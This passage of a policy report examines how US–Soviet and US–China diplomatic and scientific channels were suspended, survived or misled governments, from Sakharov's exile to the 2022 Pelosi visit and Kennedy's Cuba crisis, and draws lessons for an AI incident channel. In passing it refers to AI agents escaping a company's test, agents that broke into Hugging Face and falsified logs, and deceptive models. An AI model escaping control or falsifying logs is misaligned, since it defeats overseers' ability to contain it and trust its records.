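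In May 1980, the Academy set up a Committee on International Security and Arms Control, led by Marvin Goldberger, president of the California Institute of Technology. Talks between this committee and Soviet scientists would have fallen under the council's ban on new initiatives, so the Academy made an exception for them. Physics Today's *Soviet repression of dissidents* reported that the Academy would also press for such meetings.

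Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016) reproduces a top secret decision of 16 December 1980, in which five secretaries of the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee responded to the proposal by approving preliminary talks. The Soviet Academy had told them that a senior American Academy official thought the talks could help restore the meetings the Americans had broken off. The Soviet Academy had to clear its delegates and their instructions with the foreign ministry, then submit them to the Central Committee for approval.

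The two groups held an exploratory meeting in June 1981 and their first full session in January 1982. By 2004 they had met 30 times, according to the National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004).

The Academy separated its contacts by subject, so it could protest about Sakharov's exile without giving up talks on nuclear war. Scientists angry about the exile could boycott a laser conference while those who feared a war continued the talks. If all contact had gone through one programme with one annual agreement, the council would have had to choose between protesting and talking.

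The arrangement gave less protection against other threats. One council controlled both programmes, so a few more votes for a complete break could have closed both. In Moscow, the party leadership had to approve the arms control delegation. The talks survived because people in both capitals decided to protect them, and a plan that relies on such protection needs someone willing to exempt the talks when other contact is cut.

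An exemption also can't stop individual scientists from staying away. In October 1980, 7,900 scientists and engineers from 44 countries joined a moratorium on professional contact with the Soviet Union. One symposium there would normally have attracted 20 to 25 foreign scientists, but it was cancelled after four or five accepted. According to The Scientist, Yuri Orlov, a physicist whom the Soviet government had sent to a labour camp, later told an Academy committee that "the right thing to do is to reject scientific contacts for moral reasons". Others argued in Physics Today (1980) that Soviet colleagues had played no part in the exile and that visitors could meet dissidents and see how Soviet research worked.

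The surviving channel also could not do everything the suspended one had done. The Academy had used its wider contacts, one of its few means of helping people like Sakharov, to ask about imprisoned scientists. The suspension weakened these contacts so much that by the mid-1980s the council saw no realistic hope of getting the Soviet Academy to intervene for the prisoners. It restored the full programme in 1985, while Sakharov was still in exile.

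The National Academies' *CISAC Security Dialogues* goes too far in saying that the arms control committee provided communication "when no other channel existed". Pugwash and Dartmouth were still running, and official talks on missiles in Europe opened in November 1981. But those talks broke down two years later, and the governments did not begin new ones until March 1985. By then the committee was an established way for experts to keep discussing nuclear weapons.

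### Nuclear talks between Americans and Chinese

The Academy's committee opened a dialogue with China in 1988. Its counterpart is the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control, and the talks have involved people from China's nuclear weapons establishment. In 2008 the two sides published a bilingual glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams later attempted a much smaller one for AI. A separate branch of the dialogue, with Chinese military institutes, covers cybersecurity and crisis management.

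The National Academy of Sciences says these dialogues allow discussion "even when official relations are strained". That is the Academy's aim, and a record of meetings held during particular crises would be better evidence that the dialogues achieve it. Still, the series began before the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square and outlasted the spying scandal of 1999, so it has evidently been durable.

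Other nuclear dialogues have been more fragile. The Pacific Forum, a think tank in Honolulu, organised regular Track 1.5 talks with Chinese partners, which lapsed after 2019. The American and Chinese governments held arms control talks in Washington in November 2023, and in March 2024 scholars and former officials from both countries met in Shanghai for their first unofficial nuclear talks in five years.

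The Americans in Shanghai asked whether China might threaten to use nuclear weapons if it were losing a war over Taiwan. According to David Santoro of the Pacific Forum, who organised the American side, the Chinese participants replied that China would not need to, because they were convinced it could win with conventional forces. Officials would find that exchange very awkward. Still, the reply leaves open what Beijing would do if they were wrong.

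In July 2024 China's foreign ministry announced that it had suspended official arms control talks with the United States after only one round, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. Four months later Biden and Xi were still able to make their Lima commitment on nuclear weapons, so the suspension had left a higher official route open. But it stopped arms control officials from working through details such as missile numbers and inspection rules, which presidents don't have time to do themselves.

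### Hacking, indictments and a promise

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington began unofficial cyber talks in 2009 with the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with ties to China's Ministry of State Security. In 2011 they held two exercises. In the first, participants described how they would respond to a sophisticated computer virus. In the second, they knew the attack had come from the other country. James Lewis, who led the American side, said the first exercise went well and the second did not. An AI incident channel would usually have to handle situations like the second, harder exercise.

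The official cyber working group that the governments set up in 2013 lasted less than a year. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies and a trade union to steal commercial secrets, and China suspended the group the same day. The group closed over the problem it was supposed to discuss, whereas the official arms control talks later closed over a separate dispute about arms sales. A channel for AI incidents could be suspended in the same way if one government accused the other of causing an incident deliberately.

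In September 2015, shortly before Xi was due in Washington, American officials were considering sanctions over hacking, and Xi sent a senior security official ahead to negotiate. Obama and Xi then announced the next official agreement, under which neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through computer networks to benefit its own companies. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying on governments. The two leaders also agreed to hold ministerial talks on cybercrime twice a year and to set up a hotline for urgent cases. Suspending the working group had not prevented an agreement sixteen months later, although the threat of sanctions probably did more to produce it than any dialogue.

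Commercial hacking from China seems to have fallen. In 2016 the security company FireEye reported fewer successful intrusions by groups it believed to be in China, but the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye pointed to other possible causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the military and the publicity that American accusations had given to Chinese hacking.

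By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise, and in December prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign in association with the Ministry of State Security. Beijing denied the accusations. Outsiders can count only detected intrusions, so the earlier decline may partly have been a switch to fewer and more skilful attacks. The agreement probably reinforced a decline already under way, and there is little reason to think it changed Chinese policy permanently.

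### What carries over to AI

The clearest lesson from the ABM Treaty is that experts can change one another's minds if they meet repeatedly and have access to people in power. American AI researchers might, in the same way, persuade Chinese researchers who doubted their evidence about deceptive models. The Academy's experience suggests giving AI incidents a separate group with its own mandate, and deciding beforehand not to close it because of a protest in another field.

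The nuclear talks concerned weapons that governments owned. A handful of Soviet leaders could cancel a missile defence system if they accepted an argument against it. Private companies build most advanced AI, so a president who accepted a similar argument would still have to make companies act on it. In their cyber agreement, Obama and Xi mainly promised to restrain their own governments, and such a promise would not cover an AI agent that escaped from a company's test.

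Another part of the 2015 agreement is a closer precedent for AI. Each government promised to respond promptly when the other asked for help with malicious activity coming from its territory, even if private criminals were responsible. An incident channel could apply the same rule to AI agents, so that the victim's government could ask for help without first deciding whom to blame.

AI also changes faster than the weapons that Pugwash discussed. The ABM Treaty was signed in 1972, about eight years after the first signs that Soviet scientists were changing their minds, and the argument about missile defence was still sound by then. In two and a half years, the IDAIS statements went from describing dangers in the coming decades to describing attacks within a year. An agreement on what one model may do could be out of date before it was signed, but rules about whom to call and how quickly to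 reply would last longer.

Nuclear negotiators could also bargain over numbers. They argued over whether to allow three inspections or seven, and later agreed that each side could defend two sites against missiles. There is no agreed unit for measuring dangerous AI. Governments could count chips or data centres, but the same computers can run a harmless model or a dangerous one, and a company can copy a trained model like any other file. Commitments on AI are therefore likely to resemble the 2015 promise on hacking between the US and China, after which the two governments argued over whether China had kept it.

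Much of nuclear diplomacy dealt with deliberate acts by states, such as testing a bomb or deploying a missile. But an AI system may do serious damage that neither government wanted, and the victim cannot know at first that it was unintended.

The black boxes of 1962 were designed to help with a similar problem, distinguishing a natural tremor from a deliberate explosion. An AI company could keep a sealed record of what its agents do and show the relevant part to a neutral expert after an incident. Kennedy's caution about the instruments would still apply, because the record may not reveal who gave an agent its orders. The agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified logs, so the company would also have to keep the record on a machine its agents could not reach.

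## How one event closes several channels

When the US National Academy of Sciences broke off its seminars with Soviet scientists in 1980, it made an exception for arms control. Beijing was similarly selective in August 2022, when it closed eight official lines to Washington in a single announcement but left several others open. Most of the closed lines later reopened, and the dates are public, so the episode shows fairly clearly how channels close together and how they reopen.

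A pandemic, a law or a shortage of people allowed to speak can stop several channels at once, as a political order can. Sometimes this happens without anybody deciding to end contact.

### Eight lines in one announcement

In a call on 28 July, Xi reportedly asked Biden to find a way to stop Pelosi from visiting Taiwan, and Biden replied that Congress was independent and she would decide for herself. *US-China Relations Sink Further Amid Another Taiwan Strait Crisis* (Glaser, 2022) adds that in the same call the presidents discussed working together on climate change, health security and illegal drugs. Pelosi landed in Taipei on 2 August, and three days later Beijing stopped its cooperation on climate and drugs.

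China cancelled three sets of military talks, listed first in the table below, and suspended five other kinds of cooperation. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) gives the full list.

| Line | First known return | Time after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Talks between theatre commanders, who lead each country's forces in a region | 9 September 2024 | 25 months |
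| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | 8 January 2024 | 17 months |
| Meetings on safety at sea under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | 3 April 2024 | 20 months |
| Return of illegal immigrants | First half of 2024 | 17 to 23 months |
| Legal assistance in criminal cases | No clear date | Unknown |
| Work against transnational crime | No clear date | Unknown |
| Work against illegal drugs | By 22 December 2023 | Under 17 months |
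| Climate talks | Mid-November 2022 | 3 months |

Climate talks resumed first. Bearak and Friedman (2022) reported in *After Months of Silence, Chinese and U.S. Climate Envoys Briefly Speak* that the envoys, John Kerry and Xie Zhenhua, had met informally at least three times at the UN climate conference in Egypt in November 2022. A few days later, Biden and Xi met in Bali. A reporter then asked Kerry whether formal talks had resumed, and he said "Yes, we are talking" (CNN, 2022).

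The drug and military channels stayed closed for another year, until the Woodside summit. By late December 2023 China was again answering American requests about drug cases, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2023), and a joint working group first met on 30 January 2024 (the White House's *Readout of the U.S.-PRC Bilateral Counternarcotics Working Group Inaugural Meeting* (2024)). The Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications* gives the dates of the defence policy talks, and U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024) gives those of the maritime talks. The video call between the theatre commanders came last (Smith (2024), *Readout of Commander U.S. Indo-Pacific Command call with PLA Southern Theater Commander*).

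The evidence on migrants and crime is less complete. ABC News' *US deports 116 Chinese migrants in first 'large' flight in 5 years* says only that cooperation on migration had resumed "earlier this year [2024]". On crime, a Chinese minister cited "cooperation on individual cases" that September, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to maintain communication on law enforcement* (2024). Neither report gives the date when the suspended work restarted. By July 2026 the two countries were handing over fugitives to each other, according to Reuters.

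Some of these channels were barely in use when Beijing closed them. The defence policy talks had last taken place in September 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Defense (2024), and the maritime talks that December. Each then went about 28 months without a meeting. A group of drug intelligence officials met in November 2024 for the first time since 2018, according to the DEA's *Tenth Bilateral Drug Intelligence Working Group in Shanghai, China* (2024).

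The theatre commanders may never have spoken before the suspension. Bloomberg's *Chinese, US Military Chiefs for South China Sea Hold Call* (2024) describes the September call as their first since the suspension, while The Maritime Executive's *U.S. and Chinese Military Leaders Meet to Defuse S. China Sea Tensions* describes it as their first ever. The second version fits better with what Admiral John Aquilino, who took command of American forces in the region in 2021, told Congress. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *China Shows ‘Concerning Lack of Interest’ in Talks, DOD Says* quotes him as saying that he had been asking to meet two Chinese theatre commanders since taking the job and that neither had accepted. So Beijing's order closed fewer working channels than the list suggests.

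Beijing also chose subjects that mattered to Washington. The United States wanted China's help with migrants and drugs, and the Biden administration had made crisis communication a priority. The list contains no trade or finance talks. If Beijing came to see AI safety as mainly an American request, an AI dialogue would be an obvious addition to the next list, although its present place among the trade talks might give it some protection.

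### What stayed open and what reopened the rest

Beijing did not cut the most senior lines. John Kirby, a White House spokesman, said some military channels remained open, according to PBS's *China cuts off vital US contacts over Pelosi Taiwan visit*. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, counted four lines that were "possibly still functioning": those between the presidents, their chief foreign policy advisers, the defence ministers and the heads of the two militaries' joint staffs. In *US, China Trade Accusations Over Beijing’s Military Action Around Taiwan* (Xue, 2022), he said the cancelled talks were lower-level ones, which are generally more scripted but better at building understanding over time.

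The two foreign ministries also kept up working groups on matters such as journalists' visas and Americans whom China would not allow to leave. The Congressional Research Service (2023) reported that these groups were still meeting six months after the visit. They and the climate talks show that official contact has more than one channel. For a year after Bali, though, climate was the only one of the eight listed lines known to be open, and a climate envoy would not normally deal with a collision at sea.

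Sarah Beran's account of using Track 2 meetings to discuss how military talks might resume is good evidence that unofficial military contact survived better than official contact. The evidence on climate is weaker. Xie said at the conference in Egypt that unofficial exchanges had never stopped, according to S&P Global (2022), but Bearak and Friedman wrote of months of silence between the envoys. Both accounts could be right if scholars kept talking while Kerry and Xie did not, but Xie also had a reason to play down the break, because a breakdown in climate talks embarrassed China in front of poorer countries.

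The channels' reopening also depended on a shared cause, agreement between the presidents. At Bali they agreed to reopen talks on climate, public health, agriculture and food security, according to *The Bali Summit* (2023). The military and counternarcotics channels reopened only after the presidents met again at Woodside. Track 2 meetings may have prepared the terms, but lower-level officials and scholars could not lift the suspension.

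After the presidents agreed at Woodside to restore military contacts, the defence policy talks took less than two months to resume, the maritime talks nearly five and the theatre commanders' call almost ten. A presidential promise to open an AI incident channel may likewise take most of a year to produce a working line.

### The call that Beijing declined

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down the Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon immediately asked for a call between Austin and the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe. China declined, according to CNN (2023). The line between the two defence chiefs was one of the four on Stokes's list.

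A Chinese defence ministry spokesman said China declined the call because the United States, by using force, had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for talks between the militaries (The Washington Times, 2023). If both sides must first be on good terms, a crisis line will be closed during most crises. Still, the balloon was already down, and Beijing may have expected to hear only complaints. A government whose hospitals were still under attack from an American AI agent would have more to gain from taking the call.

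Peter Richardson of Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, told Arab News in *US, China buy time with trade truce as pressure builds* that officials often can't tell quickly whether an AI incident came from a state, a rogue actor or an accident. If the victim's government assumed the rival state was responsible, it could angrily close the channels that the two governments might have used to work out what happened.

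Washington also broke off contact because of the balloon. Secretary of State Antony Blinken called off a visit to China that month and did not go until June, according to the Congressional Research Service. So one event led each government to reject a different conversation.

American sanctions then prolonged the silence between the defence ministers. Washington had imposed them years earlier on Li Shangfu, Wei's successor, over arms purchases from Russia. China insisted that Li could not meet Austin until the sanctions were lifted, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023). When China turned down a meeting in Singapore that spring, an American defence official called the refusal the latest in a "litany of excuses". The official said in an AFP report on SpaceWar that China had declined or ignored more than a dozen requests for meetings between senior leaders since 2021. Beijing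 might have found another reason to refuse the meeting with Li, but the sanctions gave it a convenient one that arose from an unrelated dispute.

Restored lines could also close again. In November 2024, two months after the theatre commanders' call, China's defence minister, Dong Jun, declined to meet Austin in Laos. American officials told DefenseScoop that China habitually suspended and resumed military contact for political reasons, this time over arms sales to Taiwan. They also thought corruption cases inside the Chinese government had made it reluctant to show weakness in such talks. All these refusals affected official military contact, but unofficial talks on military subjects continued during 2023, and some prepared for the resumption at Woodside.

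### Travel and missing people

The pandemic affected every level of contact that depended on meeting in person. American and Chinese defence officials did not hold their policy talks face to face between January 2020 and January 2024. The two countries held both the defence policy talks and the maritime talks by video in late 2021, but Beijing's order in August 2022 stopped the video meetings as well.

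Unofficial contact did not clearly do better. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI averaged about two rounds a year from late 2019, so it apparently continued through the pandemic. The Pacific Forum's Track 1.5 nuclear talks lapsed after 2019, and unofficial nuclear talks did not resume until March 2024. The pandemic may not have been the only cause, but it would have made the talks hard to restart. Scientists could still read each other's papers because this required no visa or flight.

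A government can also run out of people to send. Saunders and King (2026), in *From Pandemic to Purges*, use a database of Chinese military diplomacy to track senior-level meetings with foreign counterparts during an anti-corruption campaign that removed many of China's most senior officers. These meetings fell from 86 in 2024 to 53 in 2025, and those held abroad fell from 43 to 18. Five of the six military members of the body that commands China's armed forces lost their posts, and officers under investigation are usually not allowed to travel or meet foreigners.

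That left Dong as the only officer senior enough to meet foreign defence ministers. He was reportedly under investigation and met no foreign counterparts between January and March 2025. The chief of the joint staff, who was the Chinese contact for another line on Stokes's list, lost his post in January 2026, and by July Beijing had not named a replacement. Lines that look separate in an organisation chart can therefore depend on one person's availability.

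Contact with Washington continued during the purge, which was not designed to end it. Dong spoke to the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, by video in September 2025 and met him in Malaysia in October. Saunders and King list the United States among the countries that the Chinese military prioritised when it had fewer people available. The purge barely affected joint exercises and warship visits to foreign ports, which don't require a minister.

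Sometimes a channel stays open but officials with authority stop attending. In 2025 and 2026, academics from China's National Defense University led the Chinese military's delegation to the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual security conference in Singapore. Dong had held ten bilateral meetings there in 2024, including one with Austin. With academics leading the delegation, China held no high-level bilateral meetings at the conference. Beijing may have wanted to promote its own conference or to avoid Hegseth. Semi-official contact continued, but it could not replace the official meetings.

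### Laws, lawyers and silence

Laws tend to affect scientists and companies before they affect presidents. Since 2011 the Wolf Amendment, a clause in the US budget, has barred NASA from cooperating bilaterally with China without special permission. In 2013 managers at a NASA centre in California went beyond the clause and turned Chinese scientists away from an international conference on distant planets. Some American astronomers announced a boycott. Frank Wolf, the congressman behind the clause, objected that it did not cover conferences of that kind, and NASA reversed the decision. The astronomers knew about the exclusion because Chinese scientists had applied and been refused. If the organisers had never invited anyone from China, there would have been no refusal to protest or reverse.

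China's anti-espionage law can have a similar effect. A revision that took effect in July 2023 widened it beyond state secrets to cover other documents and data that bear on national security and interests. A Chinese engineer may be unable to tell in advance whether the law covers the results of a safety test, so the easiest way to stay safe is to say nothing or decline the next invitation. American engineers have similar worries about export controls, especially since Washington's brief order against Anthropic in June 2026. In January 2025 the US government put Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, on its Entity List, which requires exporters to obtain a licence before supplying the company with American technology. The listing does not forbid conversation with Z.ai, but an American company's lawyers may advise against it.

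Self-censorship is the hardest kind of failure to count, because people rarely announce it. The clearest precedent is the Soviet symposium that most of the expected foreign scientists declined to attend after Sakharov's exile, although no government had ordered them to stay home. Among AI researchers, the same caution might be visible only as a drop in the number of test results shared at meetings, with attendance unchanged.

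Legal restrictions can weaken unofficial contact while governments are still talking. Supporters of unofficial contact hope for the reverse, that it will survive when governments stop talking. In 2026 the American and Chinese presidents met repeatedly while companies in the two countries grew warier of each other. Nobody at the summits could supply what an engineer would know about a misbehaving AI agent.

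### Shared money, hosts and networks

The unofficial AI dialogues also share backers and people. The Berggruen Institute has supported the Brookings–Tsinghua series and the IDAIS scientists. Tsinghua University houses the Chinese half of the Brookings series and employs two founders of IDAIS and a planner of the first Singapore Consensus. Many of the same people sign successive IDAIS statements.

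If Berggruen changed its priorities, both dialogues would have to look for money at the same time, perhaps from the same few foundations. An American sanction on Tsinghua, or a Chinese order restricting its foreign contacts, could interrupt Track 2 meetings, scientific statements and some joint research at once. Official talks would probably continue in either case. The danger is plausible, but there is no well-documented case of one funder or university bringing down all the AI dialogues. It would also be easier to reduce than most others, because a dialogue can look for a second backer.

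Most channels also depend on the same internet and telephone networks. An AI system that attacked those networks could disrupt official and unofficial contact at once, and forged messages might make people distrust whatever still arrived. Embassies offer some protection. On the night Pelosi reached Taipei, a Chinese vice foreign minister summoned the American ambassador, Nicholas Burns, to protest in person. Officials could deliver a warning the same way if nobody trusted the telephone.

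### Reliance on two leaders

Trump told Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026 that their countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their goodwill does protect official contact, since the meeting took place despite new chip restrictions and the resignation of the chief executive of the American chip company Nvidia over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy.

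The same reliance on presidents creates a shared weakness. Military talks, anti-drug cooperation and AI talks have all waited for presidents to approve or revive them. The trade truce also expires on 10 January 2027. Arab News reports that Jamieson Greer, the chief American trade negotiator, calls such extensions "compliance periods". If Washington decided in January that China had not complied, the AI dialogue could suffer along with the tariff talks.

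Official AI talks lapsed in 2025, but the Brookings and Tsinghua teams kept meeting, and the IDAIS scientists met in Shanghai and London. This is the clearest evidence that unofficial contact can survive a change of leader. However, several participants told KPBS that tension between the governments had affected the character of their talks and lowered expectations of concrete results. Samm Sacks, who joined several of the talks, found them substantive but thought their usefulness was uncertain.

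### What the cases can and cannot measure

The table compares the August 2022 order with other breaks in contact. Times refer to the first known return of comparable contact, which may have been smaller in scale than what the two sides had lost.

| Event | Channels lost | Channels kept | Time to restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakharov's exile, 1980 | Joint scientific seminars and workshops | Individual visits, unofficial arms control talks | About 5 years |
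| Spying scandal, 1999 | US–China exchanges between weapons laboratories | Academic contacts, nuclear regulators | Never fully |
| Hacking indictments, 2014 | Official cyber working group | Contact between the presidents | 16 months, to a new agreement |
| Pandemic, from 2020 | Most meetings in person | Some video meetings, published research | Up to 4 years |
| Pelosi's visit, August 2022 | Eight official lines | Leaders, embassies, foreign ministry groups, some unofficial talks | 3 to 25 months where known |
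| Balloon, February 2023 | Defence ministers' call, Blinken's visit | Embassies, some unofficial talks | 4 months for the visit, about 16 for a ministers' meeting |
| Arms sales to Taiwan, July 2024 | Official arms control talks | Contact between the presidents | No known return |
| Change of US president, 2025 | Official AI talks | Track 2 and scientific dialogues | About 16 months, to a new agreement |
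| Chinese military purges, 2025 | Many senior meetings with all countries | Exercises, port visits, some US contact | Probably by late 2027 |

Some contact continued through each of these events. That is encouraging, but it isn't enough to estimate how often channels fail together. The beta-factor formula uses the share of all failures that have a common cause, so an estimate would also require counting the times one channel failed alone, which rarely make the news. China declined or ignored American requests for military meetings, and outsiders know this mainly because the Pentagon complained. The drug intelligence group seems to have lapsed for years with little public attention. A list of famous suspensions therefore overstates the share of failures that have a common cause. Self-censorship biases the list in the other direction, because it weakens several channels without appearing as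 a failure of any of them.

The rows are also far from independent. The pandemic had already disrupted meetings between the Chinese and American militaries before the 2022 suspension. The balloon incident happened six months into the suspension, and the dispute over Li's sanctions followed. Treating these as separate tests would count parts of one long break in contact several times.

Unofficial contact clearly outlived related official contact on three occasions: after the 1999 scandal, between August 2022 and Woodside, and during the lapse in AI talks. Even if it had a 50% chance of closing whenever the official channel did, it would have a one-in-eight chance of surviving all three times, so three cases are too few to rule out a probability that high. The sample is also biased towards survival, because dialogues that survived have organisers who can describe them, and those that faded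 away may not.

None of the recent cases involved a battle between the two countries or a deadly AI accident, so they are limited evidence of how channels would hold up when a warning would matter most. They do suggest that lines needing approval in the same capital can close in one afternoon, and anyone planning for a crisis should assume that these lines will probably fail together. Published research seems much more likely to stay available, but nobody can use it to ask urgent questions during an incident, such as what an AI agent is doing inside a hospital network.

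## Mixed messages and channels without authority

Channels that survive a crisis can still mislead the governments that use them. Each added channel raises the chance that at least one will carry a false or unauthorised message, and governments can misread even truthful ones. Four faults are common.

| Fault | How it might arise with AI |
|---|---|
| Contradiction: two channels give different accounts | A Chinese diplomat says that an escaped AI agent is under control, while an engineer says it is still running |
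| False authority: the listener takes a private speaker for an official one | An American professor suggests a pause in training, and Beijing starts drafting a reply to Washington |
| Missed authority: the listener takes an official message for a private opinion | A Beijing scholar passes on an offer that a ministry has approved, and the Americans file it as the scholar's own idea |
| Double counting: one source reaches the listener by two routes | Two think tanks report a secret military model, and both heard about it from the same person |

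### One rumour, several reports

A calculation shows how much harm double counting can do. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance that a Chinese laboratory has lost control of a model, and a source then reports that it has. The source would report this 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, so the report is four times as likely if the claim is true. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds by four, from 1:9 to 4:9, which raises the probability to 31%. A second independent, equally reliable report raises the odds to 16:9, or 64%.

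If the second source was only repeating the first, the probability stays at 31%. An official who mistook the repetition for confirmation would think the claim was probably true, even though more than two-thirds of such claims would be false. The error grows with the number of channels. If the official counted four repetitions of one rumour as four independent reports, the estimate would rise to 97%.

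The official often can't tell whether a report is an echo. If there is an even chance that it is, the estimate should be 40%, well below the midpoint between 31% and 64%. This is because an echo always agrees with the original and an independent source sometimes doesn't, so the agreement itself makes an echo more likely. If an equally reliable, independent second source instead denies the claim, the probability falls back to 10%.

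Unofficial dialogues can easily produce several reports of the same remark. If three Americans from the Track 2 talks on military AI brief their old colleagues in three offices, Washington may end up with three reports of one remark. One participant told DefenseScoop that every meeting probably included someone whose job was to collect information on the Americans. The participant said this was acceptable because a report through Chinese intelligence would travel faster. But Beijing might then receive the same American remark from both a scholar and an intelligence officer, and take the second report as confirmation of the first.

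### A lunch in October 1962

On 26 October 1962, when an American attack on Cuba seemed close, the ABC News journalist John Scali had lunch in Washington with Aleksandr Feklisov, who ran the KGB's station at the Soviet embassy. Scali then took a three-point formula to the State Department. Under it, the Soviet Union would dismantle its missile bases in Cuba under UN supervision, Fidel Castro would promise never to accept offensive weapons, and the United States would pledge not to invade. Secretary of State Dean Rusk considered this the first concrete Soviet offer.

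In a private letter that arrived late that afternoon, Khrushchev asked for a pledge not to invade Cuba but promised little in return except that Soviet ships bound for the island would carry no arms. Kennedy's advisers concluded that the formula supplied what the letter lacked, and that the two together made an acceptable deal.

After the Russian intelligence service opened Feklisov's cables, Fursenko and Naftali examined them in *Using KGB Documents*. The cables strongly suggest that Moscow had not authorised any offer. Feklisov even had to explain to his superiors who Scali was. In Feklisov's version, Scali was frightened of war and was the one who wondered aloud why Castro couldn't offer to remove the missiles in return for a guarantee against attack.

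Scali always insisted the proposal had come from Feklisov. One of Feklisov's children told the Russian International Affairs Council that Scali had presented American terms. Fursenko and Naftali doubt that anyone can settle the question. They suspect the two men revived a formula U Thant, the UN Secretary General, had been suggesting since 24 October. If so, the resemblance between their proposal and Khrushchev's letter was weaker evidence than it seemed, since both could have drawn on an idea already circulating at the UN.

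Moscow made the opposite mistake with the same channel. On the evening of 26 October, Rusk sent Scali back to say that the US government saw "real possibilities" in the formula. Feklisov asked repeatedly whether Scali spoke for the White House, then waited until about midnight to cable Moscow. Nobody there expected Feklisov to be negotiating, so the cable got no priority and lay in the KGB chairman's office for four hours. By the time it went to the foreign ministry, about 15 hours after Scali had delivered the message, Khrushchev had sent a second letter demanding that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey. Washington thought he had increased his demands, but it was comparing the new demand partly with an offer he had never made.

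The confusion did limited harm because Kennedy settled the crisis through another channel. On the night of 27 October he sent his brother Robert to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, with a pledge not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove the missiles from Turkey. If he had instead issued an ultimatum based on Feklisov's terms, Khrushchev might not have known which offer he was accused of going back on.

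### Kissinger's private line

In 1971 President Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger and Dobrynin both had authority to speak for their governments, but Kissinger had not told the American negotiators about their private talks. American and Soviet delegations had been discussing limits on nuclear weapons since November 1969. The Soviet Union wanted to limit missile defences first, while Nixon wanted to limit offensive missiles at the same time. On 9 January 1971 Kissinger privately proposed a compromise to Dobrynin. The two countries would work towards an agreement on missile defences and would not start building any more land-based long-range missiles while they negotiated further limits on offensive weapons.

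In *Nixon and Arms Control*, Garrity and Mahan use Nixon's secret recordings to show why he kept this from the secretaries of state and defence, and from Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation. Nixon distrusted Smith, feared leaks and wanted the credit for himself.

That May, Vladimir Semenov, the head of the Soviet delegation, began describing to Smith terms very much like the ones Kissinger had offered Dobrynin. He did so at a dinner and then during five hours on a boat. Smith had never heard of these terms and took them for a new Soviet proposal. The State Department's *Editorial Note* prints Kissinger's telephone call to Dobrynin on 11 May, in which he complained that "our channel is not working properly". Kissinger suspected that Moscow was either confused or trying to go around the president.

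Dobrynin replied that Semenov had no authority to make an offer. He suggested at various points that the delegation was only probing, that Smith was confused, and that Semenov had tried to correct an earlier remark and made it worse. Kissinger saw both sets of messages but could not tell which explanation was true. He also could not tell Smith that Semenov's terms were not the Soviet position, because that would have revealed the private talks.

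The secrecy also led to poor drafting. Smith learned of the deal on 19 May, the day before Nixon announced it. In his own record, the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he noted that the wording was imprecise and weakened the American bargaining position by assuming that the two countries would reach an agreement on missile defences. Kissinger promised to try to fix one phrase but said it was too late for more. Secretary of State William Rogers also learned of the deal that day and was furious that nobody had told him sooner.

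Kissinger had also failed to get the word "simultaneously" into the Soviet premier's letter about the two agreements. He settled for Dobrynin's assurances and wrote memoranda recording how Washington understood them. When the formal talks resumed after the announcement, the Soviet delegation said it would discuss the offensive freeze only after the agreement on missile defences was fully negotiated. The Russian text of the announcement said "treaty" where the English said "agreement", and Dobrynin had to issue a press release confirming the English version.

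Still, the private line broke a deadlock of more than a year. In *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, Kissinger also credits it with the September 1971 agreement on access to Berlin and the announcement of a summit. He had an interest in praising his own work, but Smith, who had good reason to resent the private line, told him that he cared about the "product" rather than the process and thought the product was good. The talks produced the ABM Treaty and a five-year freeze on offensive missiles in May 1972, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*.

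The bad communication continued until then. State Department editors describe the exchanges between Smith and Kissinger as often "a dialogue of miscommunication". When Kissinger wanted advice on how to count missile submarines, which the 1971 deal had left open, Smith sent terms and said they were the best he could suggest in such a short time. A Reagan Library study of summits sums up the 1972 results as "Substantial Achievement Marred by Considerable Confusion".

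Nixon probably needed secrecy from the press and Congress to make the compromise. Keeping Smith uninformed gained him much less and caused much of the confusion. A leader who opens a private channel on AI should tell at least the head of the official delegation, who could otherwise mistake the leader's own proposal for the rival's.

### Who speaks for whom

Chinese participants in unofficial AI talks tend to have closer ties to their government than American participants do, and people on each side may wrongly assume that the other side works like their own. An American used to independent professors may treat a proposal that officials have cleared as one scholar's opinion. A Chinese participant used to colleagues who consult a ministry may assume that an American think-tank researcher has done the same. The first mistake causes the American to miss an official signal, and the second may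 lead Beijing to believe that Washington has made an offer.

A title doesn't always show whether someone speaks for their government. At an unofficial meeting, a Chinese participant remarked that 75% safety would be enough, and the American who told DefenseScoop about it called the speaker "a Chinese official". Listeners therefore had to guess whether the remark was a bad joke, a personal view or the level of risk that the Chinese military would accept. Only the last would be worth reporting to the Pentagon, and it would be alarming.

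Chinese participants have a similar problem with American former officials. A former official who briefs the Pentagon may lose that connection after an election while keeping the same title. A rule that Chinese speakers are semi-official and Americans are private would therefore be wrong in many cases.

### Two accounts of the same summit

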